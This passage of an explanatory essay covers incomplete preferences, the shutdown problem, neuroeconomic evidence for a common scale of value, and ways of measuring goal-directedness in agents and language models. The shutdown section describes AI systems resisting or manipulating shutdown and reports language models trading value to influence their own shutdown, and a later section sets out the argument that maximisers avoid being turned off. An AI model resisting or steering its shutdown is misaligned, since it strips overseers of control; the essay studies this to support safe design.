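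Wentworth interprets a gap in an agent's ranking as a tendency to keep what it already has. A committee keeps whichever career it already has, law or music, so where it ends up depends on where it started. He thinks financial markets work like this. Traders can make deals that benefit all of them, but they won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market's overall preferences depend on who became rich earlier. He also suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that people behave more like such a committee than like a single maximiser.

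The unanimity rule prevents Maya from swapping down from £40,500 to £40,000, but it can also make her miss a gain. Suppose she has the law job at £40,000 and could swap it for the orchestra, then swap the orchestra for the law job at £40,500. The money member vetoes the first swap, so she never gets the raise.

In 2023 Wentworth changed his mind. With David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, he argued that committee members would do better by making a contract that fills the gaps. In their example, John and David share a pizza and accept a new topping only if both like it more. They value three of the toppings like this:

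| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If they agree to give up both vetoes, they can go from mushroom to pepperoni in two steps, and each gains 1. David could lose from the deal if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni come up more often than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. They can fix this by deciding at random whether each veto lapses, with the probabilities set so that they eat anchovy as often as before. After such deals, the pair has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like Maya's have an incentive to complete their preferences.

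They admit that their argument isn't fully rigorous. For instance, it assumes that both members expect the same offers. Thornley objected that the argument considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, in which members decide whether to veto each step without looking ahead. Maya could instead see that the orchestra leads to the better-paid law job and accept the first swap for that reason, without deciding that she prefers music to law.

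Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) presents theorems against the claim that agents with gaps in their preferences end up playing dominated strategies. A commenter on Petersen's post worried about what critics call trammelling, in which an agent's past choices gradually fill in its gaps. Once Maya has turned down law at £40,500, Thornley's rule makes her act as if she preferred the orchestra to law at £40,000. After enough offers, she might be hard to distinguish from someone with a complete ranking. The commenter suspected that Petersen's approach only makes this happen at the start.

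### Machines that don't mind when they stop

This dispute matters in practice because some researchers want to build AI systems with gaps in their preferences, hoping that these systems would let people turn them off. To be useful, a machine must prefer some plans to others, say a plan that earns £12 to one that earns £10. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between shutdown and the £10 plan, it prefers the £12 plan to shutdown, so it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is indifferent between shutdown and the £12 plan, it prefers shutdown to the £10 plan, and may try to get someone to press the button. If there is a gap between shutdown and both plans, it has no reason to prevent people from pressing the button or to get them to press it.

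Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, develops this into a proposal for training machines to have preferences between two possible futures only if they would run for the same length of time in both. He proves that this, together with other conditions, makes a machine "neutral", meaning roughly that it never gives anything up to change how likely it is to run for a shorter or longer time. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead models shutdown as part of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences and can defer to a person.

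In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the proposal on simple agents in small grid worlds. Their training method reduces an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random while pursuing its goal well whatever the length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. On new grid worlds, agents trained with it scored 11 or 18 per cent higher on usefulness than agents trained in the ordinary way, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also tested language models in situations unlike those in training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability that they would do so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a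 Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. The share of prompts to which influencing shutdown was the most likely response fell from more than half to at most 1 per cent. These are large changes, but a model with a 30 per cent chance of giving something up to influence its own shutdown is not yet neutral about when it is shut down.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the proposal is worthwhile. He argues that designs of this kind give up a lot of performance in return for safety (a high "safety tax"), and that researchers need better evidence that machines would resist shutdown when it matters most. The usefulness scores in the grid worlds don't show whether the safety tax is high, because they measure how well an agent does given the length of its run. An agent could score highly even if it often chose to stop early.

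## A monkey choosing between juices: is there one scale of value in the brain?

Vera's choice fits an ordering that puts silence above confession, but we can't tell from her choice whether she had such an ordering in her head. Neuroscientists have looked for something like it more directly, by recording brain activity in monkeys as they choose between juices.

Imagine a thirsty monkey called Kiko. On each trial, a screen shows her two offers, and she picks one by looking at it. She prefers grape juice to apple juice when the amounts are equal, but she will give up grape for enough apple. Suppose that over several hundred trials she chooses like this:

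| Offer | How often she takes the grape juice |
|---|---|
| 1 drop of grape or 1 of apple | 100% |
| 1 drop of grape or 2 of apple | 85% |
| 1 drop of grape or 3 of apple | 50% |
| 1 drop of grape or 4 of apple | 10% |

The monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and three of apple, so one drop of grape is worth three of apple to her. If value rises in proportion to the amount, two drops of grape are worth six of apple. She should usually prefer two drops of grape to five of apple, but not to seven.

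In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad ran an experiment of this kind with two monkeys, recording 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes three types of neuron that the experiment revealed. The firing of "offer value" cells varied with the value of one particular juice on offer. "Taste" cells fired differently depending on which juice the monkey chose. The firing of "chosen value" cells varied with the value of the chosen juice, whichever it was.

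The chosen value cells are the best evidence for a single scale. Suppose one of these cells in Kiko's brain fires five times a second for each drop of apple juice she chooses. It will fire 30 times a second whether she takes six drops of apple or two drops of grape, even though the taste and amount differ. The cells' firing didn't depend on which side of the screen the juice was on or which way the monkey moved its eyes, so they weren't simply preparing a movement.

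The common-currency hypothesis is that the brain compares unlike things by placing them on one scale of value, and that their positions on this scale cause the choice. This is a stronger claim than saying that one ordering fits Kiko's choices. An ordering represents only that she prefers two drops of grape to five of apple, while a common currency also represents how much more she values the grape.

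Padoa-Schioppa and Assad later found that some of these neurons respond to a juice the same way whatever the alternative. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares them to neurons that respond to steak the same way whether the other dish is salmon or lobster. If Kiko always chooses the option with the higher value, and each value stays the same from menu to menu, her choices can't form a circle.

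### From juice to money and lives

Monkeys will also trade juice for other kinds of reward. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe an experiment in which male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity of orbitofrontal neurons reflected the rate at which the monkeys traded juice for pictures.

Studies of people usually rely on brain scans, which show activity in whole regions rather than single neurons. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list studies in which people traded money against food, money against delay, and the probability of an outcome against a number of electric shocks. In one study of hypothetical moral choices, people weighed the number of lives at risk against the chance of a successful rescue. All these studies found activity related to value in the medial or central orbitofrontal cortex. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* reports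 that part of this area also tracks the exchange rate between money and attractive faces.

In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defines value by its role in decisions and keeps it separate from pleasure, because the two are linked in complex ways that may vary with context.

### Changing the brain to change the choice

A signal can accompany a choice without causing it, so researchers have also studied how altering or damaging the region affects choices. In one kind of experiment, a monkey eats its fill of one food and then chooses between that food and another. A healthy monkey usually switches to the other. After damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex, monkeys switch much less, although their basic food preferences are intact. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also report that people with orbitofrontal damage made circular choices between foods significantly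 more often than healthy people did.

Electrical stimulation provides more direct evidence. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that a weak current raised the value of an offer and made monkeys more likely to choose it. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* reports that weak stimulation instead disrupted the comparison between offers without changing their values.

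*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, however, reports that rats chose normally with the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex switched off. According to *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, damaging or inactivating the region has had conflicting effects on choice, and several other brain regions also carry value signals. The orbitofrontal cortex can influence choices, but it may not be where the brain makes all of them.

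### Choosing without a scale

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), Hayden and Niv argue that the brain may often choose without calculating values. They accept that it can calculate them when necessary, but doubt that it does so by default.

They first point out that many other things rise and fall with value. A monkey probably pays more attention to an offer of six drops than to one of a single drop, and moves more vigorously to get it. A neuron involved in attention or movement could therefore look like a value neuron. Researchers control for some of these factors but can't control for others, such as attention that doesn't show in the monkey's eye movements.

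A neuron that only identifies a juice can also look like a value neuron if the experiment has few options. Suppose a neuron fires at a different rate for each of three juices, and the rates have nothing to do with how much the monkey likes each juice. The rates can fall in six equally likely orders. In one order they rise steadily from the worst juice to the best, and in another they fall steadily, so a third of such neurons will seem to track value by chance. This mistake is less likely in experiments that vary the amounts as well as the juices.

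Some neurons also respond to an option differently depending on its alternative. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was the better reward A, but strongly when it was the worse reward C. Hayden and Niv think such neurons reflect the result of a comparison rather than the values compared. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai had already offered a different explanation, suggesting that neurons adjust to the range of recent offers. A cell that can fire at most 30 times a second might fire ten times a second for each drop when offers go up to three drops, but only three times a second for each drop when they go up to ten. The cell would still represent value on a scale, but the scale would change with the range of offers.

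An agent can also choose by comparing options directly, without giving each one an overall score. Someone looking for a flat might pick the cheapest and consider the area only if two flats cost the same, or might prefer whichever of two flats is better on more features. The second method can lead to circular preferences, as it did for the buyer of Christmas ornaments.

Hayden and Niv's other alternative is that animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Some learning algorithms have a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect in a situation as a whole, and an actor, which stores a tendency to take each action. The tendency to take an action gets stronger when the result is better than the critic's estimate and weaker when it is worse.

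Suppose four levers give Kiko one, two, three and three drops of juice. After enough practice, her tendencies to pull them might be 0, 0, 1 and 0, so she always pulls the third lever. This gets her as much juice as possible, and an ordering with the third lever at the top fits what she does. But we can't tell from these tendencies that the fourth lever is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

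Hayden and Niv cite an experiment that seems to show people learning in this way. Participants learned which of two options won money more often, and which of two others lost money less often. They then had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. If the first won 50 pence a quarter of the time and the second lost 50 pence a quarter of the time, they would be worth 12.5 pence and −12.5 pence on average. Participants nevertheless tended to choose the option that lost money, which had been the better one in its original pair. A defender of value could say they had learned how much better each option was than its usual partner, which is still a quantity but not a fixed value they could use in every choice.

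The hardest problem for the common-currency hypothesis is that researchers infer value from choices. To show that a neuron represents value and not just preference, they need a case in which the two differ, but they have no separate measure of value to compare with preference. This resembles Reid's complaint about the strongest motive. Hayden and Niv suggest two tests that could help:

- **Adding.** Neurons should respond to a new combination of two offers of 0.1 ml of juice as they do to a single offer of 0.2 ml.
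- **Changing the preference alone.** People come to choose a thing more often if they pay more attention to it or just see it more. If neurons represent its economic worth, their response should stay the same.

Researchers report that activity in brain areas associated with value changes when they alter preferences by methods that shouldn't affect economic worth. Testing whether a neuron adds the values of two things needs care, because the two together may be worth less than the sum of their separate values. In *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, people bid for foods, other goods and bundles of them, and systematically valued the bundles at less than the sum of the items. A value neuron's activity should therefore match what the agent would give for the bundle.

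### The defenders' reply

Sripada defends the common currency against these arguments. He points out that the actor's tendencies have to be learned. If the third lever also blows a puff of air in Kiko's face, the learning process has to weigh the juice against the puff before it can make her more or less likely to pull the lever again. It does this by combining different kinds of rewards and drawbacks into one number. So an animal may need a single scale of value to learn its tendencies, even if it doesn't use that scale when it chooses.

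This reply keeps the common currency but gives up part of the original hypothesis. If Kiko now acts on learned tendencies alone, a scale of value explains how she came to pull the third lever, but she doesn't use that scale when she pulls the lever today. But tendencies alone can't explain why healthy monkeys change their choices after eating their fill of one food. Monkeys acting only on tendencies would need some further experience to weaken the old tendency before they chose differently.

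Sripada also thinks that people who use shortcuts may still use a common currency to choose between strategies or mental systems. He asks how an agent could manage so many trade-offs without one. An agent comparing 20 goods would need 190 exchange rates if it stored one for every pair, but only 20 values if it used a common scale. If one good became less useful, the agent would have to change one value instead of 19 rates. Hayden and Niv can answer that people seldom need exact rates. A thirsty person can choose an orange over a car, and someone who has to travel can choose the car, without working out how many oranges a car is worth.

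Sripada presents the common currency as an empirical claim that could be false in some areas of psychology. He also distinguishes a scale that causes choices from the utility functions of economics, which only describe consistent choices. An agent might always take the option with the highest value, but assign values that depend on which other options are available. A scale would then cause every choice, but no single ordering would fit them all.

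### Comparing sweetness with sweetness

Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, tested whether monkeys work out each option's value before comparing the options. Two monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the probability that they would arrive. For each drink, one bar showed its sweetness and another showed its probability. Depending on the bar's colour, a taller bar meant either a better drink or a worse one.

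If a monkey first combines the two bars for each drink, it should find the task harder when those two bars follow opposite rules. If it compares sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, it should find the task harder when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, follow opposite rules. Perkins and Rich measured accuracy on trials in which one drink was better in both sweetness and probability. Both monkeys made more mistakes when the bars for the same feature followed opposite rules, but opposite rules within a drink made no difference.

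The recordings from 322 orbitofrontal neurons fitted this pattern. At any time, only about 10 per cent of the neurons reflected both the sweetness and the probability of the chosen drink in the way an overall value signal should. Between 20 and 30 per cent reflected just one feature. When a monkey looked at a bar, neurons responded to the value of the feature it showed, and responded less if the other drink was better on that feature. In the commentary *Compare first, evaluate later*, Hayden (2025) suggests that the standard theory may have a key step backwards.

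Choices alone might never have revealed this. Suppose a monkey scores drinks from 1 to 5 for sweetness and for probability, and gives sweetness twice as much weight. Drink A scores 2 for sweetness and 5 for probability, while drink B scores 4 and 2. If the monkey evaluates each drink first, A gets 2 × 2 + 5 = 9 and B gets 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so B wins by 1. If it compares features first, B's lead in sweetness is worth 2 × 2 = 4 and A's lead in probability is worth 3, so B again wins by 1. The two methods always agree when the monkey adds weighted scores, and one utility function fits the choices either way. Perkins and Rich found that adding fit both monkeys' choices better than multiplying by probability, which expected utility theory requires.

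The result is evidence against the theory that the orbitofrontal cortex compares overall values, but weaker evidence against a common currency for value. To weigh a lead of 4 in sweetness against a lead of 3 in probability, the monkey still has to measure both on one scale. Sripada makes this point about psychological models in which people compare options feature by feature and add up the differences.

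Other experiments have found signals of overall value. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, offered monkeys bundles of two juices and found orbitofrontal signals that combined the two in line with the animals' choices. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, studied a different region, the amygdala, in two macaques. They identified options that a monkey liked equally, using the method that gave Ruth's taxi a utility of 0.7. Amygdala neurons responded equally to these options, even in a task without a choice. The brain may therefore compare features in one place or task and represent overall value in another.

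### Summaries of choice or causes of it

Many economists, including Milton Friedman, have claimed only that people choose as if they maximised utility, and that claim doesn't depend on this evidence. Hayden and Niv cite Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer among those who go further and treat what happens in the brain as outside economics.

Dietrich and List (2015), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, use "behaviourism" for the view that preferences only redescribe what people do. They defend mentalism, which holds that preferences are as real as electrons and other things scientists can't observe directly. Hausman also takes the mentalist view, treating preferences as states of mind.

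If preferences only summarise choices, no brain recording can show that the summary is wrong. One ordering could fit all of Kiko's choices even if she chose entirely by learned tendencies. Neural evidence could still help a behaviourist, for example to predict what she will choose from a new menu. It could also refute the stronger claim that nothing inside her corresponds to the ordering.

Findings about the brain matter more to mentalists, but their view doesn't require a common currency either. Kiko could have a real preference for grape juice if a direct comparison, or activity spread over many regions, led her to choose it. Dietrich and List reject the radical view that brain processes should replace mental states in explanations of behaviour. So failing to find value neurons in one region would not show that she has no preferences. But if nothing in her brain played the role that mentalists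 give to preferences, their account of her would be false.

Stimulation could help show whether Kiko has one scale or many separate comparisons. Suppose a drop of grape is worth three of apple to her, and a drop of apple is worth two of water, so a drop of grape is worth six of water. A weak current then raises the value of a drop of grape to four drops of apple. If she uses one scale, a drop of grape should now be worth eight drops of water, even if the researchers never offered her grape and water together while adjusting the current.

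If one drop of grape is still worth only six drops of water, the current has changed only the comparison between grape and apple. While it is on, the monkey will tend to choose one drop of grape over three and a half drops of apple, the apple over six and a half drops of water, and the water over the grape. A mentalist could say that each of these is a real preference, but no single ordering would contain all three.

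## A robot that only twitches: can any behaviour be called maximising?

A small robot can twitch its arm or keep it still at each of three steps. Its wiring makes it twitch at steps 1 and 3 and keep still at step 2, whatever else happens. Neuroscientists can argue about whether Kiko's brain contains a scale of value. The robot plainly contains none, but it still maximises a utility function.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave a recipe for finding one, which others had used before him. An agent's policy is the rule that fixes what it does after each possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. Take any policy. Let an action have a utility of 1 if it is what the policy requires after that history, and 0 if it isn't, and add up the utilities over all the steps. For the robot, the eight possible sequences score as follows:

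| Total utility | Sequences |
|---|---|
| 3 | twitch, still, twitch |
| 2 | twitch, still, still; twitch, twitch, twitch; still, still, twitch |
| 1 | twitch, twitch, still; still, still, still; still, twitch, twitch |
| 0 | still, twitch, still |

The robot's own sequence ranks highest. The same method works for every policy, because the function built from a policy gives that policy 1 point at each step, and any other sequence loses a point the first time it departs from the policy.

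For the same reason, we learn nothing about the robot when we learn that it maximises some function of this kind. It can face seven different histories (one before step 1, two before step 2 and four before step 3), so it could have any of 2⁷ = 128 policies. Each policy has its own function, so none of the 128 is ruled out. Suppose we have seen a twitch and then a pause. One function gives 1 for twitching next, and another gives 1 for keeping still. Both fit what we have seen, and we can't choose between them without knowing what the robot will do at step 3, which is the same problem Reid raised about the strongest motive.

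Giving every outcome the same utility would work too, as it would have for Nina's divisions of the money. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) notes that such a description never leads to a false prediction, but only because it leads to no real ones.

### What follows from the recipe

Shah was attacking an argument that advanced AI will be dangerous. The argument starts from the conclusion of the coherence arguments, that a very capable machine will look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. It then adds that such maximisers are dangerous, because almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and avoid being turned off. But if all behaviour maximises some utility function, then the twitching robot is also a maximiser, even though it is harmless.

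The danger comes from goal-directed behaviour, which is, roughly, consistently doing whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. A machine that wanted to twitch as many times as possible would be goal-directed. It might guard its power supply, since it couldn't twitch without power. Our robot just twitches, and does nothing to prevent someone from unplugging it. So a system isn't necessarily goal-directed just because some utility function fits its behaviour.

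Some systems may still have goals. The recipe fits chess programs and people as well as it fits the robot, so it can't be evidence against their having goals either. Shah thought that people would probably build goal-directed machines, and that a machine that calculated with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed. But he argued that these claims are about how people build machines, and that no theorem about utility establishes them.

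### One agent, one history

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, broadly agreed with Shah and argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that the problem is more fundamental. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to an agent's preferences over possible outcomes at a single moment. Only one of those outcomes can happen, so most of the preferences are hypothetical. A real agent makes choices over time and lives through only one history, so we first have to decide what "coherent" means for it.

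Ngo considers two answers. In his example, an agent pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. If its preferences are about whole histories, it may like round trips. No series of choices could then be incoherent, because some utility function always gives the highest value to whatever history happened.

If its preferences are instead about the state of the world at an instant, the agent has paid $150 to return to nearly the state it started in. It is now older, has new memories, and may be sunburned. We usually ignore such differences, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore them. The example of Clara's last apple raised the same difficulty about describing options, and here it affects every choice an agent makes.

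Preferences about states also leave out some sensible goals. Suppose a writer wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. You can't tell from the state of the world in any one year whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier years may be missing or false. Ngo thinks people who care about keeping promises or acting virtuously also care about histories. He therefore proposed that we stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and instead talk about goal-directedness, which is more openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

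### When the function is a good theory

Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's reasoning but thinks it misses how closely utility and goals are connected. On Fernandez's view, a utility function fits the robot but is a bad theory of it, because using one makes a program that predicts the robot's behaviour longer and no more accurate. A program without one can just print "twitch, still, twitch". A program with one has to list what the robot does in order to define utility, then model the whole situation, work out the consequences of each action, and pick the action with the highest utility.

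A good chess program, by contrast, is easier to predict by asking which move would help it win than by working through its code by hand, which would take far too long. "It wants to win" is a short description that predicts a great many moves. Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed when the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as maximising utility. Behaviour then counts as goal-directed when a simple utility function predicts it, so the function made to fit the robot's twitches doesn't qualify.

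A program's length depends on the programming language, though Fernandez points out that changing the language alters the comparison by at most a fixed amount. That amount could easily decide the result for three twitches, but it matters less as the record of behaviour grows.

Fernandez also offers a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if you can best predict it by treating it as a maximiser. Shah objected that this is too broad. Some of his relatives understand their laptops best as things that want to do this or that, but that gives them no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world. The shortest-program version avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on how much the observer knows.

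*Measuring Coherence and Goal Directedness in RL Policies* turns a related idea into a practical test. A policy counts as goal-directed if it resembles policies that are optimal for some reward, and as coherent if it resembles policies that are optimal when a few states carry nearly all the reward. A trained classifier measures the resemblance.

### Pressure from the inside

Shah's recipe uses only an agent's behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that an agent can look coherent without being coherent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other couple is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are still, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument.

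Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could say that the program wanted exactly this series of purchases. But suppose it has internal preferences for a better membership and for saving money, and weighs them differently each time. By its own standards it is wasting a dollar a week, so both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it chooses.

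Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose an agent will sometimes trade ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen. If it becomes consistent, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one peculiar sequence of trades for its own sake. It will also waste less and so get more of what it already wanted. She presents these as plausible hypotheses and hasn't tested them.

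The pressure to become consistent acts only under certain conditions. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make it worth attention, respond to the loss by wanting to be consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. Outsiders with power over the agent can also supply the pressure. It may often be too weak to matter; people have had a very long time to become consistent, for example, and still aren't.

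The twitching robot has no preferences, so it is under no pressure. Critics also object to Grace's account here, because it needs preferences that exist separately from behaviour. In a footnote she suggests that something may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. One critic answered that preferences identified this way still come from behaviour, so Shah's recipe applies to them. The example of the two cars suggests a possible solution, which is to find evidence of preferences other than behaviour. We could learn about the couple's quarrel by listening at the window, but with a machine someone would have to examine its internal workings.

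### Counting only how things end

Yudkowsky, one of the writers Shah was criticising, replied that the recipe doesn't address the argument as it was intended. Developers train machines by scoring outcomes, and a machine that keeps returning to where it started scores lower. Training therefore favours machines that behave as if they had a consistent ranking of outcomes.

Shah's defenders accept that this could be right, but they want people to argue openly for the premise it adds, that the machine will care about outcomes and little else. One of them imagines a class of teenagers trading in a pretend stock market. The teenagers care only about making the prices show their favourite silly numbers, not about ending up with pretend money, so there are easy profits everywhere. Someone replied that those teenagers would soon run out of money, and that players who wanted profits would then make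 most of the trades. If so, the market would become coherent even though many of the people in it never were.

With the premise added, the claim can fail. Suppose each twitch of the robot's arm flips a lamp's switch, and utility may depend only on whether the lamp is on after step 3. The robot always twitches at step 3. If the lamp is on just before, the robot turns it off, though it could have left it on, so "off" must be at least as good as "on". If the lamp is off just before, the robot turns it on, so by the same reasoning "on" must be at least as good as "off". The two must therefore be equally good, so the hypothesis that the robot prefers one of them is false.

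A policy in this world specifies whether the robot twitches or keeps still at each of three steps, with the lamp on and with it off, so there are 2⁶ = 64 policies. Steps 1 and 2 make no difference, because step 3 can always correct them. Of the four possible rules for step 3, one always leaves the lamp on and one always leaves it off. The other two, always twitching and always keeping still, fit neither a preference for ending with the lamp on nor a preference for ending with it off. So the hypothesis that the robot prefers one final state to the other rules out 32 of the 64 policies, whereas Shah's recipe ruled out none.

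Wentworth and Lorell prove a more general result in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), for worlds without chance where the agent can see everything relevant. Some policies are optimal only for a utility function that makes all final states equally good. These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together, as the robot's choices linked "on" and "off".

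The theorem needs its restrictions. If utility can also depend on what happens along the way, every policy is optimal for some utility function, as in Shah's recipe. The same happens if the final state includes a perfect log of the robot's movements, because the robot might then want the log to be "twitch, still, twitch". We also have to see what the robot does when the lamp starts on and when it starts off. If it runs only once, starting with the lamp off, the lamp ends up off, and "it wanted the lamp off" fits perfectly. This is Ngo's difficulty that an agent lives through only one history. Experimenters can avoid it by resetting the robot and running it again, which historians can't do with a person.

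### Agents and devices

Several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness. Most start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict it. A falling stone fails this test because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it falls in a curve, while Newton's laws do. A thermostat is borderline because "it turns the heating on when the room is cold" is about as simple as "it wants to keep the room warm".

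Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made this into a calculation. They moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons, and compared two kinds of explanation for its path. A "device" chooses its next move from its last move and what is directly in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The researchers started with even odds between the two and used Bayes' rule to update them. In this table, a lower number means that the explanation made the path less surprising:

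| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The numbers are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so the difference between two of them can be converted into odds. For the path straight to the balloon, the difference is 6.85, which gives odds of about 940 to 1 (e^6.85) that the triangle is an agent. For the random path, the odds are about 12 to 1 that it is a device, though neither explanation predicts that path well.

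Something doesn't have to act perfectly to count as an agent. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted. So did a triangle that set off for one balloon and then went to another, provided the researchers allowed agents to change their goals.

Orseau and colleagues call these probabilities subjective because they depend on which explanations the observer considers. The wall-follower counts as a device partly because the only goals on the list involved balloons. Someone who added "stay close to the wall" to that list might get a different answer.

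### A number for a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define maximum-entropy goal-directedness, a measure of how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a certain goal predicts what it does. For each level of success at that goal, they work out the most random behaviour that would achieve it. They then take the score of whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real one, and subtract the score that pure guessing would get.

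Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average score, in natural logarithms, is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving each move a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0, and one that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because it is unlikely to be avoiding the cheese by accident.

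By the same measure, if the lamp is equally likely to start on or off, the robot's goal-directedness towards the lamp's final state is 0, because a preference for "on" or "off" predicts the robot's movements no better than guessing. But its goal-directedness towards its own movements is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08, the maximum for three steps. Choosing to measure goals over movements lets us use Shah's recipe again. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every policy without randomness gets the maximum score for its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. They therefore think there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. They propose measuring goals in terms of other things, such as states of the world.

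They also tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a corner of a windy grid without falling off a cliff. Its score fell towards zero as they made its moves more random. The score also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. When they used the measure to search for the goal, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target and a narrower goal than the real one explained its moves better.

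In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any such number can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese scores 0, just like a mouse that isn't looking. If there is cheese, we can still ask whether the mouse wants this piece or any piece, and whether it wants to eat it now or save it. With a second mouse, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which soon makes the calculation unmanageable. They conclude that the score measures how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this, saying that a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal but may not show that there is no goal.

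### Can't or won't

A system may also miss its goal because it isn't able to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a slightly unreliable measuring tool. The researchers estimated each model's measuring skill by testing it on measuring alone. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's skill is enough to reach 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. It scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger job. Encouraging prompts helped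 only a little.

These measures all rely on outward behaviour, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists precise, measurable definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things the field lacks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internal representations of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved across grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

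The model was less consistent when the researchers added a key. If the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games that keys are worth having. "Reach the goal square" therefore predicts most of its moves, but not all.

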